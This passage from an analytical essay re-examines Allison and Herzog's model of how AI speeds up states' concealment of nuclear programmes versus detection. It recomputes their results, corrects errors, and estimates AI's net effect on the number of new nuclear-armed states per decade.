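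The hiders improve along an S-curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as they approach a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since 2025 and g is the speed of progress.

| Scenario | Early doubling time of P | g | What the speed is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 0.23 | The spread of 3D printing and similar tools |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.33 | Moore's law, and the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models |
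| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.19 | The pace at which some AI capabilities were doubling in 2025 |

The detectors improve in steps. With ordinary progress, D rises by 5 points after three years and by 4 more after seven, ending at 59. In a "moonshot", governments invest early and heavily, and D rises by 12 points after one year, 10 more after three and another 10 after six, ending at 82. The upgrades might include AI-enhanced monitoring or a fleet of heat-sensing satellites.

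The gap sets the chance of detecting an attempt:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(κ × (P − D)))

κ is 0.4 normally and 0.6 with the moonshot, which makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. Governments start secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year. An optional "opportunism" term raises that rate towards 0.20 as the hiders' lead grows, with half of the increase in place at a lead of 40 points.

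These are the expected numbers of undetected attempts in ten years:

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the effects of moderate progress in AI, but that in the fastest case governments would gain more from restricting the technology or reducing the motive to build a bomb than from improving detection.

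### The same results from one multiplication

Detection in this model works almost like a switch. It falls from 90 to 20 per cent as the gap moves from about 5 points in the detectors' favour to 5 points in the hiders' favour. Outside that narrow band, the model detects either nearly every attempt or only one in ten. Without opportunism, the result is therefore close to

0.05 attempts a year × 0.9 × the number of years in which the hiders lead.

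With limited AI, P overtakes D after 6.27 years, so the hiders lead for the remaining 3.73 of the ten years, and the shortcut gives 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.73 = 0.17. With transformative AI they lead for 8.93 years, which gives 0.40. Adding the moonshot lowers this to 0.39, because the larger upgrades delay the hiders' lead by only about four months.

To reproduce the results, a reader would need the detection formula above, which is the paper's fifth equation. The second equation and the formula in the appendix have the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make detection almost impossible when the detectors are 30 points ahead. The published results match the fifth equation, so the opposite sign looks like a mistake in the write-up and not in the simulation.

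The opportunism results are harder to reproduce. Recalculating with the stated settings gives about 0.42 for disruptive AI instead of the reported 0.36, and about 1.34 for transformative AI instead of 1.44. If the attempt rate responds twice as steeply to the hiders' lead as the paper states, the results are 0.36 and 1.43, so the simulation may have used a different setting from the one in the text. The ranking of the scenarios is the same either way.

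### Why the detectors lose

The hiders' ceiling is 120, while the detectors never get above 82, even with the moonshot. If AI brings P near its ceiling early in the decade, the hiders win because of how the ceiling was set. Allison and Herzog describe the ceiling as a stylised stand-in for limits on material. They also try ceilings of 100 and 140, but even 100 is well above 82.

With a ceiling of 80, the moonshot would prevent more than two-fifths of undetected attempts in the fastest scenario, whereas in the published version it prevents almost none. The change in ceiling lowers expected undetected attempts with transformative AI and the moonshot from 0.39 to about 0.22, but leaves them at about 0.39 with ordinary detection. Nobody knows whether the right ceiling is 80 or 120, because the index doesn't correspond to anything people can measure.

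The near-zero result for limited AI with the moonshot also depends on ending the analysis after ten years. Allison and Herzog treat the hiders as never catching up in this case, but by their formula P passes 82 about four months after the decade ends. With no further gains on either side, a fifteen-year run would produce about 0.21 undetected attempts, compared with 0.39 under ordinary detection. The moonshot would still be worthwhile, but as a four-year delay rather than a permanent solution.

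AI speeds up the hiders in every scenario, while the detectors' gains are fixed in size and date. This may be justified for the IAEA, because public agencies adopt new tools slowly, but research on sensors could speed up as well. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. That scenario is hypothetical and concerns submarines, but since the hiders' pace varies roughly fivefold in the model, the detectors' pace could reasonably vary somewhat too.

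The fastest scenario also assumes that a state's ability to hide doubles as quickly as general AI capabilities, but a model's being twice as good at writing software does not make a centrifuge plant correspondingly harder to detect. P combines building a bomb faster (which raises s_u and s_d) with avoiding discovery (which lowers d), while the sum for N keeps them separate.

Even faster AI progress would hardly change the result. If P doubled every four months instead of every seven, the hiders would take the lead after about seven months instead of thirteen, and the result would rise from 0.40 to 0.42. Without opportunism, it can't exceed 0.45, its value if the hiders lead for all ten years. For the same reason, bringing an upgrade forward achieves little in this scenario. Moving the first ordinary upgrade from year three to year one would delay the hiders' lead by about seven weeks.

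The slower scenarios are more sensitive to the starting values. Allison and Herzog say that their results are stable if the initial gap changes by a fifth. But with limited AI, narrowing the gap by a fifth, by starting P at 26 instead of 20, raises the result from 0.17 to 0.23, an increase of more than a third. The model also starts with a detection chance above 99.9 per cent, because the detectors are 30 points ahead. That is higher than the 90 per cent target used to set κ, and much higher than the 60 per cent assumed above for a secret plant over ten years.

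Allison and Herzog acknowledge most of the model's limits. They present it as a way to structure thinking, not a prediction, and use scenarios because analysts lack the data to assign probabilities. They also say that the attempt rate leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics, and that real decisions to build a bomb are not independent.

One of their sensitivity results needs correcting. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 per cent, because undetected attempts are proportional to one minus that minimum (0.85 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.94). Their appendix reports that lowering the minimum from 25 to 5 per cent raises the risk by about a quarter, which agrees with the formula. This matters for funding decisions because the halving claim makes wide-area air sampling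 look far more valuable than the model implies.

### From undetected attempts to nuclear-armed states

To convert the model's results into new nuclear-armed states, take the central values reached above for the chance of success, 0.45 for undetected attempts and 0.30 for detected ones. Without opportunism, the model has 0.5 attempts in ten years. With limited AI, 0.17 of them go undetected and 0.33 are detected, so

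N = 0.17 × 0.45 + 0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.18.

With transformative AI, the same calculation gives 0.21. Undetected attempts more than double, but the number of new nuclear-armed states rises by only about a fifth, because many of the attempts that AI helps hide would have succeeded anyway.

Opportunism has a much larger effect. In the fastest scenario it raises the number of attempts from 0.5 to about 1.65, which gives N ≈ 0.71. The moonshot then lowers N to about 0.46, almost entirely by discouraging attempts. It cuts the number of attempts to about 1.07 but reduces the share that escapes detection only from 87 to 84 per cent. So in this model, too, the number of governments that try matters more than the chance of catching each one.

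Even the difference between the limited and transformative AI scenarios is not quite AI's net effect, because the limited scenario was not designed to represent a world without advanced AI. It continues the trends of 2000 to 2020 and is the closest of the three to such a world, but it includes language models that level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student.

### The sum with illustrative values

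The formula for N is easier to understand with simple numbers before the estimates go in. Suppose that 0.5 attempts begin in a decade, that outsiders detect 80 per cent of attempts in time, and that 80 per cent of undetected and 30 per cent of detected attempts succeed. These values are illustrative. Then

N = 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.20.

If AI raises detection from 80 to 90 per cent, half as many attempts go undetected and N falls to 0.175. If there were 14 per cent more attempts, that gain would be cancelled (0.40 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.14). Even perfect detection would lower N only to 0.15, and 33 per cent more attempts would cancel that.

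The gain is small because detected programmes still succeed 30 per cent of the time. If governments stopped all but 5 per cent of them, the same rise in detection would outweigh an increase in attempts of up to 60 per cent.

| Change in detection | Extra attempts that cancel it if 30% of detected attempts succeed | If 5% of them succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 14% | 60% |
| 80% to 100% | 33% | 300% |

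Faster programmes reduce the benefit of detection further. If AI also raised the success rate to 90 per cent for undetected attempts and 35 per cent for detected ones, the average chance of success with 90 per cent of attempts detected would be 40.5 per cent. That is slightly higher than the original 40 per cent, so N would rise even if no additional government tried to build a weapon.

Deterrence lowers N. If the higher risk of discovery persuaded one government in ten not to start, N would be 0.18 with the faster programmes and 0.16 without them. Without the faster programmes, fear of AI-empowered rivals would have to increase attempts by 27 per cent, instead of 14 per cent, to bring N back to 0.20.

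### The sum with the estimates

The central baseline has 1.1 attempts, a 60 per cent chance of timely detection, and success rates of 45 per cent for undetected attempts and 30 per cent for detected ones. This gives 0.40 new nuclear-armed states in a decade without advanced AI.

Most of AI's effects can be written as factors that multiply this baseline.

| Effect of AI | Central estimate | Factor |
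|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI-empowered rivals | 9% more attempts | 1.09 |
| The bomb looks easier to build | 5% more attempts | 1.05 |
| Likely discovery deters governments | 5% fewer attempts | 0.95 |
| Better detection | d rises from 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Better response | s_d falls from 0.30 to 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Faster programmes | 7.75 years instead of 10 | 1.27 |
| All together | | 1.23 |

Allison and Herzog expect AI to make a bomb look easier to build. The 5 per cent assigned to this effect is a new assumption. The effect should matter for a few states, but many of the most capable ones already know that they could build a bomb. The figure is small, and it happens to cancel the deterrent effect of better detection.

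Multiplying the baseline by 1.23 gives 0.486. Adding 0.005 for enrichment plants that spread partly because of AI's demand for electricity brings N to 0.49. In the central case, AI therefore adds about 0.09 nuclear-armed states per decade, or roughly one per century. If arrivals were independent, the chance of at least one new nuclear-armed state in the decade would rise from 33 to 39 per cent.

The factors other than faster programmes multiply to 0.97, so without that speed-up AI would slightly lower the number of nuclear-armed states. The estimated increase therefore depends on the assumption that AI shortens a typical programme by more than two years.

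This calculation may count some failures twice. The factor of 1.27 assumes that each programme has a 10 per cent chance of ending in any year, and some of those endings follow from discovery, which the detection row also covers. An alternative is to let the shorter programme reduce d directly, which leaves d at 0.63, and to recalculate the other causes of failure over 7.75 years. AI still adds about 0.12 if a shorter programme also gives other governments less time to stop a programme they have found, and about 0.05 if it does not.

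The rise in d from 0.60 to 0.72 applies to secret plants. For declared facilities, the estimated gain was only about three percentage points. If a quarter of attempts used declared facilities, the average gain would be about ten points, and N would increase by less than 0.01.

### Modest and fast AI

The terms tend to move together. AI that can run much of an engineering project can also search more satellite images, and it gives other states more reason to fear whoever controls it. So estimating whole scenarios makes more sense than combining the lowest value of one term with the highest of another.

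| | Modest AI | Central | Fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a programme | 9.5 years | 7.75 years | 6 years |
| Rise in the yearly discovery rate | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| d, before counting the time saved | 0.635 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| s_d, before counting the time saved | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Attempts | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| N with AI | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Net effect | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.28 |

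The modest case assumes that AI changes nobody's motives. The small gains in speed and detection then nearly cancel out, and the net effect is far too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fast case, the yearly chance of finding a secret plant doubles, the largest increase of all the cases. That would raise d to 84 per cent if programmes still took ten years, but they take six. The number of attempts also rises by a third, the top of the range for the effect of fear of AI-empowered rivals. The enrichment term stays at 0.005 because new plants would take years to negotiate and build however fast AI progressed.

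Politics could offset much of this. Suppose AI is just as fast but governments' motives follow the low case described earlier. Attempts then fall by 8 per cent instead of rising by 34 per cent, and AI adds 0.07 nuclear-armed states instead of 0.28. If the major powers also used evidence from AI to apply pressure early and together, lowering s_d to 0.20, the net effect would be −0.02 states.

### What decides the sign

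The next table changes one term of the central case at a time, using the ends of the ranges reached above.

| Term | Value that favours nonproliferation | Net effect | Value that favours proliferation | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts from fear of AI-empowered rivals | 8% fewer | +0.02 | 34% more | +0.21 |
| Length of a programme | 9.5 years | +0.01 | 6 years | +0.19 |
| s_d | 0.20 | +0.02 | 0.33 | +0.16 |
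| Yearly discovery rate | Doubled | +0.06 | 10% higher | +0.12 |
| States added by AI's demand for electricity | 0 | +0.09 | 0.05 | +0.14 |

No single change makes the net effect negative, but setting any two of the top three rows to their favourable values brings it to about −0.05. AI would prevent 0.14 nuclear-armed states in a decade if every term took its most favourable value, and add 0.49 if every term took its least favourable. Both extremes are unlikely.

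The sign of the net effect depends mostly on motive and programme speed. The discovery rate matters less than either, although much of the technical work on AI and proliferation aims to improve it. In the central case, even perfect detection would leave a net effect of about +0.02, because 27 per cent of detected attempts would still succeed without any speed-up from AI.

It is useful to know how far each term would have to move, on its own, to bring the net effect to zero:

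| Term | Central value with AI | Value that makes the net effect zero |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a programme | 7.75 years | 9.8 years |
| Attempts in the decade | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| s_d, before counting the time saved | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| d, before counting the time saved | 0.72 | None |

The estimate in the first row is the most fragile. If AI saved less than about two and a half months of a ten-year programme, it would lower the number of nuclear-armed states. A sceptic who thinks that plants and managers delay everything else could easily believe the saving is that small. Someone who accepts even a one-year saving should expect AI to raise that number, unless another term is also more favourable than the central estimate.

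The benefit of saving a year depends on which year is saved. In a cross-national analysis, Robison finds that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to acquiring nuclear weapons and drops dramatically once it has them. The calculation above assumes the same risk every year. Suppose instead that a programme has a 5 per cent chance of ending in each of its first five years and 15 per cent in each of the last five. Its chance of lasting ten years is still about 34 per cent. If AI removes 2.25 of the early years, the programme's chance of finishing rises to 39 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if AI removes 2.25 of the late years.

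With these success rates, AI's net effect would be about +0.04 if it saved time early in a weapons programme and +0.16 if it saved time late. Paper design can start early and run alongside construction, so help with it probably saves time in the safer early years, if it saves any. Help with fixing an enrichment plant that isn't producing would save time in the more dangerous later years. Tests of what AI models can do for a weapons programme would therefore be more informative if they covered industrial fault-finding as well as design questions.

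Deterrence could also change the sign of the net effect, and it has the least evidence behind it. The central case assumes that better detection persuades one government in twenty not to try. If it persuaded almost one in four, the net effect would be zero. Allison and Herzog's opportunism term covers the reverse case, in which governments see that hiding has become easy and more of them try. Both effects depend on what leaders believe about detection capabilities, which they can't observe directly. If an intelligence service used AI to find one secret plant and then published the evidence, that might deter more attempts than a better detection system that nobody knew about.

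The central result does not depend much on how much discovery lowers a programme's chance of success. If discovery made no difference, AI would add about 0.15 nuclear-armed states, because better detection and response would achieve nothing. If discovery lowered the chance of success from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, and AI cut the second figure by the same tenth, AI would add about 0.06.

Governments may also react to the forecast itself. Miller suggests in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that the old belief that reactors would spread the bomb was partly self-defeating, because people who held it adopted policies that kept it from coming true. The same could happen with AI. The central estimate allows for some improvement in enforcement, but not for a major new effort by governments alarmed at what AI might do.

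The size of the net effect also depends on the baseline. If AI changes each term by the same proportion, it adds about 0.06 nuclear-armed states to the low baseline of 0.25 and about 0.23 to the high baseline of 1.0. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* supports a baseline above 0.25. It predicts that more countries besides Iran will move closer to building weapons as debates about nuclear deterrence intensify and technical barriers erode.

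However, a state can move closer to nuclear weapons without acquiring them. Bunk recounts that after India's test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to go nuclear. Only three have acquired nuclear weapons since. An estimate that assumes every worried and capable state will attempt to build them will overstate the effect of AI and of every other factor.
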